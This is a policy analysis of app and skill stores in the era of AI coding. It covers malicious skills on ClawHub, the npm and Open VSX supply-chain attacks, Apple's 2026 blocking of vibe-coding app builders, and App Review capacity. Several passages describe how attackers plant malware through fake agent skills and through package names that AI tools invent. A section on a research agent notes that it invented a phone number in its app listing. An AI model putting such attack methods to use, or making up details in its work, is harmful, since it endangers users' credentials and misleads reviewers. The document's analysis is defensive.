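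ClawHub labels uncertain cases suspicious and leaves the decision to the user. In May, 38% of skills had this label. One was a television remote control by an OpenClaw maintainer, which had control channels that its description didn't properly disclose. With warnings on so many skills, people will probably learn to ignore them, as they may with SmartScreen's warnings about new programs.

ClawHub seems to have got better at handling hidden files. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that one of its newer scanners can't read compiled Python code, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains it. Rejecting whatever a scanner can't read would also have stopped the skill with 22 megabytes of filler.

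### Why AI coding tools depend on stores like these

An AI coding tool usually builds a program partly from existing code packages. If you ask for a budget app, it will probably use packages to read the bank's files and draw the charts. It chooses the packages and runs the command that installs them, and each package may bring in dozens more. Most JavaScript packages come from npm, a registry where developers can publish without prior review.

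An experienced programmer might notice that a package is only a week old or has a misspelled name, but someone who can't program is unlikely to check. Coding tools also sometimes reference packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install it. Having the AI write everything itself would avoid these risks, but it would replace well-tested code with new code, which is a bad idea for something like encryption.

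In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing credentials from developers' computers and using them to publish infected versions of packages those developers maintained. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages, then announced that it would require stronger login checks for publishing and make access tokens expire sooner. A minimum account age would not have stopped the worm, because the accounts belonged to real developers whom others already trusted.

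Extensions for code editors have a similar problem, since they usually run with the user's permissions and often update automatically. In October 2025, malware called GlassWorm got into Open VSX, an extension store that many AI code editors use. The attackers wrote part of the code in invisible characters, so a person reading the file would have seen only blank space there. An automated check for such characters is easy to write and could have done better than a careful human reviewer. The store's operators revoked stolen access tokens and planned to scan extensions when developers publish them.

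Coding agents now use skills too, and attackers are using them to spread malware. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July 2026 with copies of popular skills. Each copy included a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file from the same folder. In late November, 487 public code repositories still carried the malware, most of them copies of other repositories. One of the fake skills was still on skills.sh, a skill directory, where it had passed three security audits.

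### Whether missing review caused the harm

Almost any review would have caught much of the February campaign on ClawHub. Its 335 skills used nearly identical tactics, so a reviewer who recognised one could have searched for the rest. The attackers might then have tried subtler tactics, but those would have taken more work.

A lack of review may not explain why ClawHub did so badly. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026. Neither registry vetted its skills, but the researchers confirmed only 157 (0.16%) as malicious.

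Part of the difference comes from their stricter method. They counted a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved in a test environment, where each run lasted at most 60 seconds. A skill that works by persuading a person to install something else might do nothing in such a test. But their first, broader search flagged only 4.4% of the skills. Even if all of those had been malicious, the rate would have been little more than a third of the rate Koi found on ClawHub.

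Rapid growth doesn't explain the gap, because the other two registries reached 98,000 skills within three months. Growth did make human review harder. ClawHub gained about 7,800 skills in the two weeks after Koi's audit. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would have taken about 16 people working full time, which is a lot for a young open-source project.

Skills from all three places could run with the user's full privileges, so wide permissions don't explain it either. They do explain why each infection could do so much damage. The SparkCat malware on phones could steal only the photos that users had let it see, while one malicious skill could expose a person's passwords, private documents and savings. Sandboxing the agent would reduce this danger but wouldn't protect someone who pastes the attacker's command into the Terminal.

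Attackers probably chose ClawHub partly because its users were valuable targets. Koi classified 111 of the malicious skills as cryptocurrency tools, and users had often connected OpenClaw to their email and other accounts. Still, programmers who use the other registries also have credentials worth stealing.

The simplest explanation for the gap may be that one group flooded ClawHub. Without the 335 skills from the main campaign, Koi would have found six malicious skills among about 2,500, or 0.24%, which is close to the rate in the other two registries. One publisher dominated those registries too, with 54% of the confirmed malicious skills. Liu and colleagues found that its skills shared 26 lines of text.

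If a few prolific attackers publish most malicious skills, limiting how many skills a new account can publish could help more than reviewing every skill. Antiy identified 12 accounts that published 1,184 malicious skills, an average of almost 100 each. If ClawHub had allowed each new account only five skills in its first month, those 12 accounts could have published 60 in that time, and the attackers would have needed 237 accounts to publish all 1,184. Few honest newcomers would have noticed the limit. But attackers can create accounts in advance or buy old ones, and the limit wouldn't stop a worm like Shai-Hulud from using established developers' accounts.

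## Apple's 2026 dispute with Replit, Vibecode and Anything

In early 2026, Apple held up updates to several AI app builders that it had already approved for the iPhone. It cited Guideline 2.5.2, the rule against downloading code that changes what an app does. The dispute was mainly about previews, the working copies that people try out while making an app. Apple was much stricter than ClawHub, which let almost anyone publish instructions and code for an AI agent.

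The dispute centred on three companies. Replit hosts software that people create by describing what they want. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates* puts Replit's latest valuation at $9 billion. Vibecode specialises in making phone apps on a phone. Anything is a smaller builder that raised $11 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $100 million.

### From blocked updates to Replit's return

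Of the three companies, Anything had trouble first. Apple approved its iPhone app in November 2025 and had begun blocking updates by December, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement*. That same month, Replit introduced a way to build iPhone apps. It released an update to its own iPhone app in January 2026, then couldn't release another for four months.

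The blocks became public on 18 March, when The Information reported that Apple was holding up updates to Replit and Vibecode until the developers made changes. Apple confirmed that it had told some developers they were breaking longstanding rules, but said it had no rule against vibe coding itself. Sources told The Information that Apple was close to approving both apps.

Anything then submitted an update that opened previews in a web browser. Apple rejected the update and, on 26 March, removed the app itself from the store. On 2 April Anything complained publicly that Apple was "scared" of vibe coding. The app returned the next day, and the company celebrated with a weekend programming contest. When AppleInsider looked for the app on 6 April, it was gone again.

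Accounts of Apple's second removal of Anything differ. Landymore's *Apple Is Blocking Vibe Coding Apps From the App Store, Infuriating Developers* relays a Financial Times report that Apple removed the app within a day of restoring it and again cited the ban on downloading code. *Apple Boots Vibe Coding Apps*, a second-hand summary, says Apple objected to Anything marketing itself as an "iOS app builder" that could export code and submit apps to the store with one tap. Apple may have given both reasons, but the Financial Times had seen some of the messages between the two companies, so its account deserves more weight.

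On 30 April, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Apple's justification a lie and said he was prepared to prove it in court, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026). On 15 May he announced that Replit had "worked things out with Apple" and released its update. Neither company explained what they had agreed, and AppleInsider (2026) noted that they didn't say whether Replit had changed its previews.

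Anything was still out of the App Store in early May, and there seems to be no later report of its return. heise online's *Vibe-Coding* reported in May that Apple had not immediately approved Vibecode's updates. It is unclear whether Apple approved them later, and neither company appears to have announced an outcome.

### Where a generated app runs

When someone uses one of these builders on an iPhone to make the household budget app, the builder can run the preview in several places. These differ in how much of the phone the budget app can access.

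*From Zero to 300K Users in One Year*, an account by Software Mansion, the contractor that helped build Vibecode, describes how Vibecode ran generated apps inside its own app. Vibecode fetched each generated app as a bundle of JavaScript, stored a copy on the phone and ran it with React Native, a framework that lets JavaScript control ordinary iPhone buttons and menus. An app run this way can use any phone function that Vibecode has included and has permission to use. Vibecode kept its own credentials and sensitive logic out of the generated code, and checked the code's requests to online services before passing them on. This should have protected the accounts behind those services, but it wouldn't stop a generated budgeting app from misusing a camera or photo library that Vibecode had made available.

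Replit handled previews differently. It told Apple that the generated code ran on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer on a server) and that its iPhone app only displayed the result in a web view, a browser window embedded in the app. Replit compared this to opening a link inside a social media app. The comparison is good, but a typical web page includes JavaScript that runs on the phone, so some generated code does reach the device. This may partly explain why Apple could describe the code as downloaded while Masad called the charge a lie.

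Apple's WebKit engine confines JavaScript in an app's web view much as it does in Safari. The main difference is that the app can add its own scripts to the page, read what the user types and build a bridge that lets the page call some of the phone's functions. A page in Safari has no such bridge to the app, and the user can see the page's address.

Replit already used another method for apps built specifically for the iPhone. In January 2026, it told users to preview these apps by scanning a QR code with Expo Go, a separate app for testing React Native software. The budget app would run inside Expo Go and use the functions available there. The generated app stays out of Replit's own app, but it is still downloaded code running inside another app.

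Finally, the user can install the budget app as a separate app with its own sandbox and permissions. A developer with a Mac can do this for testing before any review. Apple must approve any app distributed through the App Store, and both Replit and Vibecode help users submit apps.

| Where the budget app runs | What it can reach on the phone | Who used or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the builder, through React Native | Functions the builder includes and has permission to use | Vibecode |
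| In a web view inside the builder | What WebKit allows, plus anything the builder shares through a bridge | Replit, for web apps |
| In an outside browser | What the browser allows | Apple, as a remedy |
| In a separate testing app | Functions the testing app includes and has permission to use | Replit, for iPhone apps |
| As its own installed app | What its own permissions allow | Apple's normal route |

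### The changes Apple asked for

Apple proposed different remedies to Replit and Vibecode. It wanted Replit to open generated apps in an outside browser, according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*. Vibecode heard that Apple would probably approve its updates if the app stopped generating software for Apple devices.

Apple's request to Replit follows fairly naturally from a worry about unreviewed code inside a reviewed app. That worry makes the request to Vibecode harder to justify. Apple reviews a generated iPhone app when a user submits it to the store, while a web app avoids App Review. Asking Vibecode to give up iPhone apps would therefore push its users away from the route with the most checks.

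A more charitable explanation is that Vibecode ran only its iPhone apps through React Native, with more access to the phone than a web page gets, so dropping them would have been a simple way to end those previews. But Apple could have asked Vibecode to end the previews and let it keep building iPhone apps for submission.

Anything had the least success. Its developers said they tried four technical approaches to address Apple's complaints, and that Apple rejected all of them (9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*). Apple told the company that previews amounted to downloading code. When Anything removed the previews, Apple rejected the app for offering only "minimum functionality". Apple also rejected Anything's browser previews, which is strange because it had proposed browser previews to Replit. The two apps may have differed in some other way that mattered,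 but Apple hasn't said so.

The two sides also disagree about how well Apple explained itself. Apple said it had stayed in consistent contact about the violations, and heise online's *Apple blocks updates for vibe-coding apps* mentions three phone calls over two months in which Apple suggested solutions. Masad said Replit had repeatedly submitted new versions without getting clear feedback. Both accounts could be roughly true if Apple described its objection on the phone without saying exactly which design would pass.

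### Apple's argument and the replies to it

Apple hasn't published its full reasoning, but its statements suggest it believes that code it has reviewed is safer than code it hasn't, and that an app that runs other apps can become an app store without any review. Apple concludes that generated apps must run outside the app that built them.

Apple told the Financial Times that it designed App Review to protect users' privacy and security, according to PYMNTS's *Apple’s Vibe Coding App Curb Leaves Startups Frustrated*. Reviewed apps are probably safer on average. On Android, apps installed from Google Play were much less likely to be unwanted than apps people installed by opening a file themselves, though differences between users may explain part of the gap.

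However, that evidence is about software from other people. Someone previewing their own budget app has little reason to fear a malicious publisher. A mistake is more likely, such as leaving a database open to strangers, and App Review would probably miss it in a finished app too. Masad said Replit runs its customers' apps in isolated environments and keeps their databases private. If so, Replit's precautions probably reduce this risk more than an inspection by Apple would. David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also rejected security as a good reason for the blocks, but his firm has invested in Replit.

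The second premise is stronger. Boing Boing's *Apple bans vibe coding apps from the App Store* summarizes Apple's position as the view that a builder that puts other apps on people's phones is in effect running its own store. Several of Vibecode's features fit this description. Users could start their generated apps from a home screen widget. They could also share an app through a link that opened it as an App Clip, a small part of an app that runs without a full installation, so the recipient could be using a stranger's program that Apple had never seen. With more than 300,000 registered users, Vibecode could have become a substantial channel for such programs.

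These features go well beyond what a preview needs. A builder could let people run only the apps they had made themselves and require review before anyone else could open them. Apple would keep control over distribution, and people could still test their work. The makers of iSH argued for a similar distinction when they said Apple should consider who supplies the code. A dishonest user could still persuade someone to generate a harmful app, but that takes more effort than sending a link.

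Even if both premises are right, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Apple already lets ordinary apps show unreviewed web pages. If a news app can display a page it has never loaded, it isn't obvious why Replit can't display one that its user has just made. One possible answer is that a builder's main purpose is to produce new functions, while a news app only occasionally shows an outside page. That difference is a reason to check what the builder shares with the page, but it doesn't show that the page itself is more dangerous.

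Apple's own texts also give the builders some support. The developer licence allows an app to download interpreted code if the new features fit its "intended and advertised purpose". An app builder advertises that it makes and runs apps, so a preview fits that purpose fairly well. A separate licence condition against creating a store might rule out Vibecode's sharing feature, but it is hard to apply to a private preview. However, a developer could satisfy the licence and still break Guideline 2.5.2, which makes no allowance for an advertised purpose and also covers code that changes "other apps".

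### Earlier approvals and similar apps

Developers also complained that Apple enforced the rule unevenly. Replit said it had followed Apple's rules for years, and Anything had passed review only weeks before its updates stopped. Mac developer Tsai asks in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026) why Apple blocked updates if the apps already broke a longstanding rule. Tsai suggests that Apple either should have rejected the apps long before or was applying a new policy to old apps.

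Apple's earlier approval of these apps suggests that the rule was unclear, since its reviewers and several well-funded companies had all apparently thought the apps were acceptable. The approval is weak evidence that previews are safe, because App Review has also approved apps containing malware.

It is also odd that Apple blocked updates to the apps but, according to The Information, left the earlier versions available. Anyone who downloaded Replit in April would have got the January version, presumably with the same previews that Apple objected to. Apple may have wanted to avoid harming existing users while it negotiated, which is reasonable, but it probably wouldn't have left those versions available if it had thought the previews were an urgent danger.

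Vercel's v0, which has similar features, continued to receive updates. Apple had recently approved Lovable when Masad spoke at the end of April, although heise online reported around the same time that Lovable had no iPhone app. When Apple first removed Anything, 9to5Mac's *Apple steps up crackdown on vibe coding apps* noted that similar apps remained in the store. Tsai also quotes a suggestion that the design app Canva could face the same objection, because people can use its AI to make quizzes and other small interactive items.

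This doesn't prove that Apple treated identical apps differently. An app that shows its results as pictures, or opens them in Safari, would conflict less with guideline 2.5.2, and little public information exists about how v0 and Lovable handled previews when Apple approved them. But Apple could easily have answered the charge by describing a design it accepts. Anything's co-founder, Dhruv Amin, asked Apple to either "stop enforcing the rules in this weird way" or change the guideline to allow previews.

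### How much safer a preview is in Safari

The security gain from Apple's browser remedy depends on where the preview ran before. The remedy does improve security for an app like Vibecode's, because a budget app that moves from React Native to Safari loses direct access to the builder's phone functions and has to ask for the user's location or camera as a website. The budget app also loses some useful features, because a web page can do less than an iPhone app.

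Moving Replit's web view to Safari achieves much less. WebKit runs the page in both cases, and the generated code on Replit's server doesn't change. If the budget app's database is open to strangers, it stays open when the user views the app in Safari. A page that steals passwords can also steal them in Safari, though a visible address may help some people notice that something is wrong.

The improvement comes mainly from separating the page from the builder. Replit's iPhone app can no longer read what the user types into the page or give the page access to the phone's functions, though Replit would still receive any data the page sends to Replit's servers. This separation protects people somewhat if the builder is dishonest or has a badly designed bridge. But the bridge is part of the app the developer submits, so reviewers could look for one and reject apps that share too much.

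Apple's SFSafariViewController would also give most of the same protection, without making people leave the app. It opens a web page in a Safari window within an app, shows the page's address and prevents the app from reading or altering the page. If Replit showed previews this way, users would avoid the constant switching between two apps that heise online expected them to dislike. It isn't publicly known whether Apple or Replit considered this.

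A reader of Tsai's blog pointed out that iPhone owners can still use Lovable's website, and the same is true of other builders that work in a browser. Someone can open the builder in Safari, ask for a budget app and run it there without Apple reviewing either. The ban on embedded previews therefore leaves most of this unreviewed code available on the phone. It does stop the code from running inside an Apple-approved app, where people could wrongly think Apple had checked it. This concern seems fair, but a clear label on the preview might address it.

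### Xcode and Apple's commercial interest

Apple has been adding AI from Anthropic and OpenAI to Xcode, its tool for building apps. Since version 26.3, people have been able to build whole apps in Xcode without knowing a programming language. Xcode runs only on a Mac, but Replit and Vibecode let people do similar work on a phone, so they compete with Xcode and may also give some people less reason to buy a Mac.

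Web apps create another possible conflict. If someone generates a budget web app instead of subscribing to one from the App Store, the App Store developer loses a sale and Apple loses its commission. Gene Burrus, a competition lawyer, told The Information that Apple had blocked competing apps and features before, according to The Decoder.

Masad suspected that the real problem was Replit's new ability to build and release iPhone apps from a phone. He pointed to charts of how many apps people were making with Replit, and said he was willing to direct developers to Xcode if necessary. The timing fits, because Replit added the feature in December and its updates stopped soon afterwards. But the feature also gave reviewers a legitimate reason to look at the app again.

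Apple's actions don't fit a purely commercial motive very well. Opening Replit's previews in Safari would not protect Apple's commissions, since it sends people to the open web, where Apple usually earns none. Apple also left v0 alone, although v0 specialises in web apps. And if Apple mainly wanted to stop Replit from making iPhone apps, it failed. When Replit's update finally appeared, Replit launched a promotion inviting users to import projects from Lovable, Base44 and v0 and turn them into mobile apps.

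The remedy Apple proposed to Vibecode is the best evidence that Apple acted for commercial reasons, since it would have removed a competitor to Xcode while still allowing unreviewed web apps. It seems most likely that Apple was genuinely concerned about unreviewed code, applied a broad rule inconsistently and had little commercial reason to hurry. Apple's internal messages might show otherwise, but they aren't public.

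### What the delay cost

Replit's app went about four months without updates. By March, it had fallen from first to third among free developer tools in the App Store. Replit partly blamed the missing updates, but a rival's growth could also have caused the drop. The version that Apple finally approved brought Agent 4, Replit's newest AI agent, to the iPhone. It also let users run several agents in parallel and added tools for combining a team's work, according to iClarified's *Replit Resolves App Store Dispute With Apple, Releases Agent 4 for iPhone* (2026).

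The damage to Replit's business was probably modest. Masad said the company would survive losing the iPhone app. Replit was on course for about $1 billion in annual revenue, and most of its product runs on servers, where it can make changes without Apple's approval. In January, for example, it patched a serious security flaw in all its customers' development environments. Fixing a flaw in the iPhone app itself would require Apple's approval, so blocking an update that contains a security fix can leave users less safe.

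Anything was much less able to withstand the disruption. It spent more than three months trying to get updates approved, and four redesigns didn't save the app. Amin said that people had used Anything to publish thousands of apps in the App Store, including one for managing emergency workers. The company switched to a service that builds an iPhone app in the cloud when a user sends it a text message, and it planned a desktop program for previews. Customers could still make apps, but they could no longer build and test them in one place on the phone.

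The largest of the three companies reached an agreement with Apple, and the smallest apparently didn't. This may be because their apps worked differently, but a company worth $9 billion can also afford a lawsuit and several months of delay, while a startup that has raised $11 million may run out of money before it finds a version that Apple accepts.

Apple's actions seem to have pushed other builders toward Android. Bloom reported unexplained rejections from Apple and opened its mobile app builder on Android first. Amin also expressed interest in Android. If many builders do the same, Apple will have reduced the amount of generated software that runs inside iPhone apps, but some of it will run on other phones instead.

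### The rules since May

Apple revised its guidelines in June 2026 but did not settle the question of previews. ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026) highlights changes to the wording on other app stores and on protecting children. 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines* reports that Apple also added stricter language about apps that "do not add value to the App Store". That language could affect what people make with a builder, but it doesn't specify where the builder should run previews.

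*Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the October changes were about harmful content and deceiving reviewers. The new rule against bait-and-switch apps doesn't fit an app builder that openly tells reviewers it will create new software after approval. Apple could have used either revision to say which kinds of preview it allows.

No court seems to have considered whether a preview counts as downloaded code either. Replit settled two weeks after Masad threatened to sue. Ex-Human, an AI company, sued Apple in April, but over the removal of its chatbot and photo apps for alleged dishonesty (iClarified, *Apple Sued by AI Startup Over App Store Ban*, 2026). A ruling in that case could affect how much evidence Apple must give a developer it removes, but it would be unlikely to settle the question about previews.

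Developers therefore still have to submit an app to find out whether Apple will approve it. In June, a month after Replit's update, the maker of an educational coding app wrote on Apple's developer forum that Apple had rejected the app under Guideline 2.5.2, even though users could see and edit all the code before running it (*Guideline 2.5.2 Rejection for Educational Coding App*). Those are the main conditions of Apple's education exception. The developer asked what else reviewers wanted, and the forum's reply recommended booking a one-to-one consultation with App Review.

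## AI-made submissions and the capacity of App Review

Since Apple objected to the app builders, the one clear way to get a generated app onto the iPhone is to submit it to the App Store as a separate app. Many more people now do this because AI tools have removed most of the work needed before submission. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app before, released a scrapbooking app in May 2026 after about a week's work. People have downloaded it 20,000 times, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). Apple has to review every such app and every update.

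### New apps, updates and repeat submissions

In June 2026, at Apple's annual developer conference, WWDC, Tim Cook said the App Store was receiving "well over 1,000 submissions" every hour, according to 9to5Mac. That was close to the previous year's rate. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives a total of 9,100,620 submissions for 2025, or about 1,040 an hour. The rate had risen sharply by October 2026, when Apple said it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks. That is 2,250 an hour, more than twice the 2025 average.

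Apple's totals include both new apps and updates, and count an app again each time its developer resubmits it. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates activity in app stores, counts only new apps that reach the store. By its estimates, the number of new apps per year peaked at about 890,000 in 2016, fell to about 420,000 in 2022, and recovered to about 600,000 in 2025. Twice as many new apps appeared in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be well above the 2016 peak.

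| Period | Figure | Whose figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.1 million (175,000 a week) | Apple | New apps, updates and resubmissions |
| Early 2026 | Over 200,000 a week | Apple | New apps, updates and resubmissions |
| About July to October 2026 | 378,000 a week | Apple | New apps, updates and resubmissions |
| 2025 | About 600,000 | Sensor Tower | New apps published |
| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | Sensor Tower | New apps published |
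| January to June 2026 | About 560,000 | Sensor Tower | New apps published |

MacStories' *App Store Chaos* cautions that Sensor Tower extrapolates without direct access to Apple's sales data. Sensor Tower's counts also don't show how developers made the apps. The Information calls AI coding tools the likely cause, and the timing fits, since Anthropic and OpenAI released popular coding tools in the first half of 2025.

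In 2025 Apple rejected over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). Including the 600,000 new apps it approved, Apple received about 1.8 million new-app submissions, a fifth of all submissions. It rejected about two thirds of new-app submissions but only about one in nine updates. A new app probably takes much more work to review than an update.

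New apps can't account for most of the growth in submissions in 2026, though. About 280,000 extra new apps reached the store in the first half of the year, or about 11,000 a week. Even if Apple rejected two submissions for every one it approved, that would be only 32,000 extra submissions a week, while Apple's weekly total rose by about 200,000. The periods don't match exactly, but most of the increase probably came from updates and repeat submissions, which AI tools also make quicker to produce.

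Sensor Tower estimates that downloads grew only 3% in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and 2% in the first half of 2026. Apple's weekly average implies about 48 billion for 2025, so the two may define downloads differently, and the growth rates are probably more useful than the totals. Apple is therefore reviewing many apps that hardly anyone will install. Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, told the New York Times that this isn't necessarily a problem for a store without physical shelves. He was more worried about junk, and about bad actors finding it easier to get something past review.

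### Who waits for approval

Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) reports accounts of long delays from several small and mid-sized game studios. They were used to approval within 24 to 48 hours, but some were now waiting several weeks. One had five apps in Apple's queue for over a week, though Google Play had approved all five within 24 hours. The studios contacted the site themselves, so they may not be typical, and they stayed anonymous to protect their relationships with Apple.

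Apple replied that reviews took 1.5 days on average, and 14 hours for minor updates. It had given the same 1.5-day average in the spring, when the volume was little more than half as high. Both sides could be right, because Apple also said it was now prioritizing updates to existing apps. If four fifths of submissions were minor updates that took 14 hours each, the rest would have to average about five days for the overall average to be 1.5 days. One mid-sized studio with a five-year-old game told Mobilegamer.biz that its updates were as quick as ever.

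Apple said in July that it consistently reviewed 90% of submissions within 48 hours. If that was still true in the autumn, nearly 38,000 submissions a week were taking longer.

Google Play has had a surge too. Appfigures, another analytics firm, found that new releases in the first quarter of 2026 were up 60% across the two stores together and 80% on Apple's alone, according to poweredbyai.app's *The App Store is booming again, and AI may be why* (2026). In April they were up 104% across both stores and 89% on Apple's, so Google Play must have been growing faster by then. But the studios said Google's review times had stayed about the same.

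Google relies heavily on automated checks, which probably helps. It also requires an app from a personal account to keep 12 testers in a closed test for 14 days before general release, according to Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026), a log by one developer who builds apps with AI tools. A hobbyist may therefore get an app onto the App Store sooner than onto Google Play, even if Apple's review takes a week.

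### How many minutes each submission gets

The 1.5-day average is mostly time in a queue, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spends looking at an app. Apple said in the spring that a human must review every submission, with help from AI tools. It doesn't seem to have published a recent number of reviewers. The best-known figure, about 500, comes from testimony in Apple's 2021 trial against Epic Games.

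Five hundred people working 40 hours a week have a total of 1.2 million minutes. If they spent all of it on reviews, with no breaks, training or replies to developers, they would have just under seven minutes for each submission at the 2025 rate and a little over three at the autumn 2026 rate. At the 2026 rate, if they spent only one minute on each update and new apps still made up a fifth of submissions, they would have about 12 minutes for each new app.

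Apple has probably hired more reviewers since 2021. To give every submission ten minutes at the current volume, it would need about 1,575 full-time reviewers. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be about $158 million, which is less than half of 1% of the $34.2 billion that Appfigures estimates Apple took from in-app purchases in 2025. Apple could clearly afford this, so the shortage of review time is largely its choice, although finding and training good reviewers would take a while.

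### An AI agent's trip through App Review

Kapoor and colleagues showed how little effort a submission can now take by having an AI agent publish an iPhone app. The agent, OpenClaw, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on its own virtual Mac. It built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it for review in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People stepped in five times. One intervention, over the lost credentials, was avoidable. The others dealt with a software crash or with steps that Apple reserves for humans, such as confirming a login and approving the release. A person also had to set up the developer account beforehand. These requirements tie each account to a real person but do little to limit how many apps that person's agent can submit.

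The researchers think a better setup could cut the $1,000 cost by about 90%. Preparation took another eight hours of human work and $50, but most of that would not be needed again for a second app. They warned Apple four weeks before publishing because they expected agents to start submitting apps in large numbers.

App Review approved the app despite visible faults. A sound switch did nothing, and the screenshot in the store listing had formatting errors. The agent had also invented a phone number from a range reserved for fiction, which a simple automated check could have caught. None of these faults endangered users, and a reviewer might reasonably let a broken switch pass, but the approval suggests that the review was not very thorough. The agent never had to answer an objection from Apple, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have handled a rejection.

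### The open database a reviewer doesn't see

More time would help reviewers notice a broken switch, but it wouldn't reveal that the budget app's database is open to strangers. The app contains a key for accessing the database, which anyone who downloads the app can extract. This design is normal and is safe if the database limits what each user can read. Without that limit, the app looks the same because it requests only the rows it needs, but an attacker can use the key to request all of them.

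Finding the flaw requires sending the server a request that the app would never make, as Deng and colleagues did in their audit of live AI-built applications. Their sample was mostly web applications, so the high rate of vulnerabilities they found may not hold for iPhone apps. But an iPhone app can use the same kind of database with the same limit missing.

Apple's figures suggest that App Review rarely acts on leaks of user data. Of the 2.1 million submissions Apple rejected in 2025, about 1.35 million broke its performance rules, which cover crashes, incomplete apps and inaccurate listings. Only about 151,000 broke its safety rules, which include the requirement to protect user data. That requirement also isn't among the ten most common reasons for removing an app from the store, and the tenth accounted for just 158 removals. Apple may have privately asked some developers to fix leaks,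 which these figures wouldn't show.

Caddora's log is consistent with this. Apple sent the developer's apps back 13 times between August and November 2026. Seven of these cases were about the store listing, such as the word "iPhone" in an app's name or the word "free" in a screenshot. Most of the others were about how the apps worked, such as a subscription price that the app didn't show. None was about server security. The log covers only one developer, whose servers may have been secure, but it shows that a good deal of reviewers' attention goes to store listings and how apps work.

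Apple could test for open databases without using much of its reviewers' time. It could require two demo accounts for any app that stores personal data, then have an automated tool log in to one and try to read the other's records. A dishonest developer could pass by restricting access during review and loosening it afterwards, but the test should work well on careless developers, who are the most likely to have made the mistake and have no reason to hide it. Apple would need to repeat the test periodically, since a developer can change the database without submitting an update.

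### How more submissions produce more mistakes

Even if App Review stays as accurate as before, more submissions mean that it will approve more harmful apps and reject more harmless ones. Suppose 1% of submissions are harmful, and Apple catches 90% of these but wrongly rejects 2% of harmless submissions. These rates are invented because nobody outside Apple knows the real ones.

| Weekly submissions | Assumption | Harmful submissions approved | Harmless submissions rejected |
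|---|---|---|---|
| 175,000 | 2025 volume | 175 | 3,465 |
| 378,000 | Same accuracy and same share of harmful submissions | 378 | 7,484 |
| 378,000 | All the extra submissions are harmless | 175 | 7,525 |
| 378,000 | Hurried reviewers catch 80% and wrongly reject 3% | 756 | 11,227 |

If the extra submissions all come from honest hobbyists, users are in no more danger than before, but wrongful rejections more than double. The share of rejected submissions that are harmful drops from about 31% to 17%. A reviewer used to the old rate of harmful apps will suspect too many honest developers.

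If reviewers are also rushed, they approve even more harmful apps and reject even more harmless ones. Stricter review would catch more harmful apps but reject more harmless ones, and more lenient review would do the opposite. To reduce both kinds of mistake, Apple needs a better test or more time for each app.

Apple provides little data on its own mistakes. In 2025 it approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, but most of those developers had presumably fixed something. Developers appealed against 26,305 app removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It also restored 499 accounts after 10,127 appeals. Apple judges these appeals itself, so the low rates don't necessarily mean that it seldom makes mistakes. They also cover only removed apps and closed accounts, not rejected submissions.

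### Automated review

Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it had expanded its use of automation, improved its detection of abuse and added safeguards against developers who resubmit an app without fixing it. The safeguards seem especially sensible, since AI tools make it easy to keep resubmitting an app until a reviewer happens to approve it.

Developers complain that the automation makes careless mistakes. One studio said that its rejections seemed automated and relied on inaccurate conclusions, and that reviewers had overlooked its test accounts and notes. Apple rejected Joe Fabisevich's app Plinky for showing subscriptions that he hadn't submitted for review, but Fabisevich said they had been in the app for over two years (Tsai, 2026, *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing*). Nobody outside Apple can tell whether software or a human reviewer made these decisions.

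Automation suits questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a phone number is real or whether one account can read another's data. It is riskier for matters of judgement, such as whether a game is too similar to existing ones, unless a person checks the result before the developer receives it.

### Rules against template apps and spam

Apple faced an earlier wave of mass-produced apps in 2017, when many small businesses bought nearly identical apps from companies that made them from templates. In June of that year, it banned apps made with "a commercialized template or app generation service" (Reisinger, 2017, *Apple Is Quietly Scrubbing the App Store*). Under the current, milder rule, Guideline 4.2.6, such apps are allowed if the provider of the content submits them directly, but the services should not submit apps for their clients.

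For AI-built apps, guideline 4.2.6 mainly determines whose name is on the submission. Someone who makes a budget app with an AI tool and submits it from their own account complies with the guideline, whether or not the tool counts as an app generation service. The rule prevents the problem seen on Android, where some online generators signed thousands of customers' apps with one certificate. It also requires each maker to join Apple's developer programme, which discourages some people from submitting. But it doesn't limit how many apps a member can submit.

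Guideline 4.2.6 also suggests that a service could instead put all its clients' content into a single app, such as a restaurant finder with a page for each restaurant. This would mean far fewer submissions. It works for restaurant menus, but an AI app builder that put its customers' programs into one app would run into the rule that Apple used against Replit and Vibecode.

The spam rule, Guideline 4.3, deals with volume more directly. One part forbids developers to submit several versions of the same app under different identifiers. Apple rewrote the other part in June 2026 and now rejects new dating, wallpaper, flashlight and simple timer apps, among others, unless they are better than existing apps or "meaningfully different" from them. Apple may also remove existing apps of these kinds if their developers don't update them or if they "do not attract customers". Developers who repeatedly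 submit low-effort apps, such as drinking games, can lose their membership.

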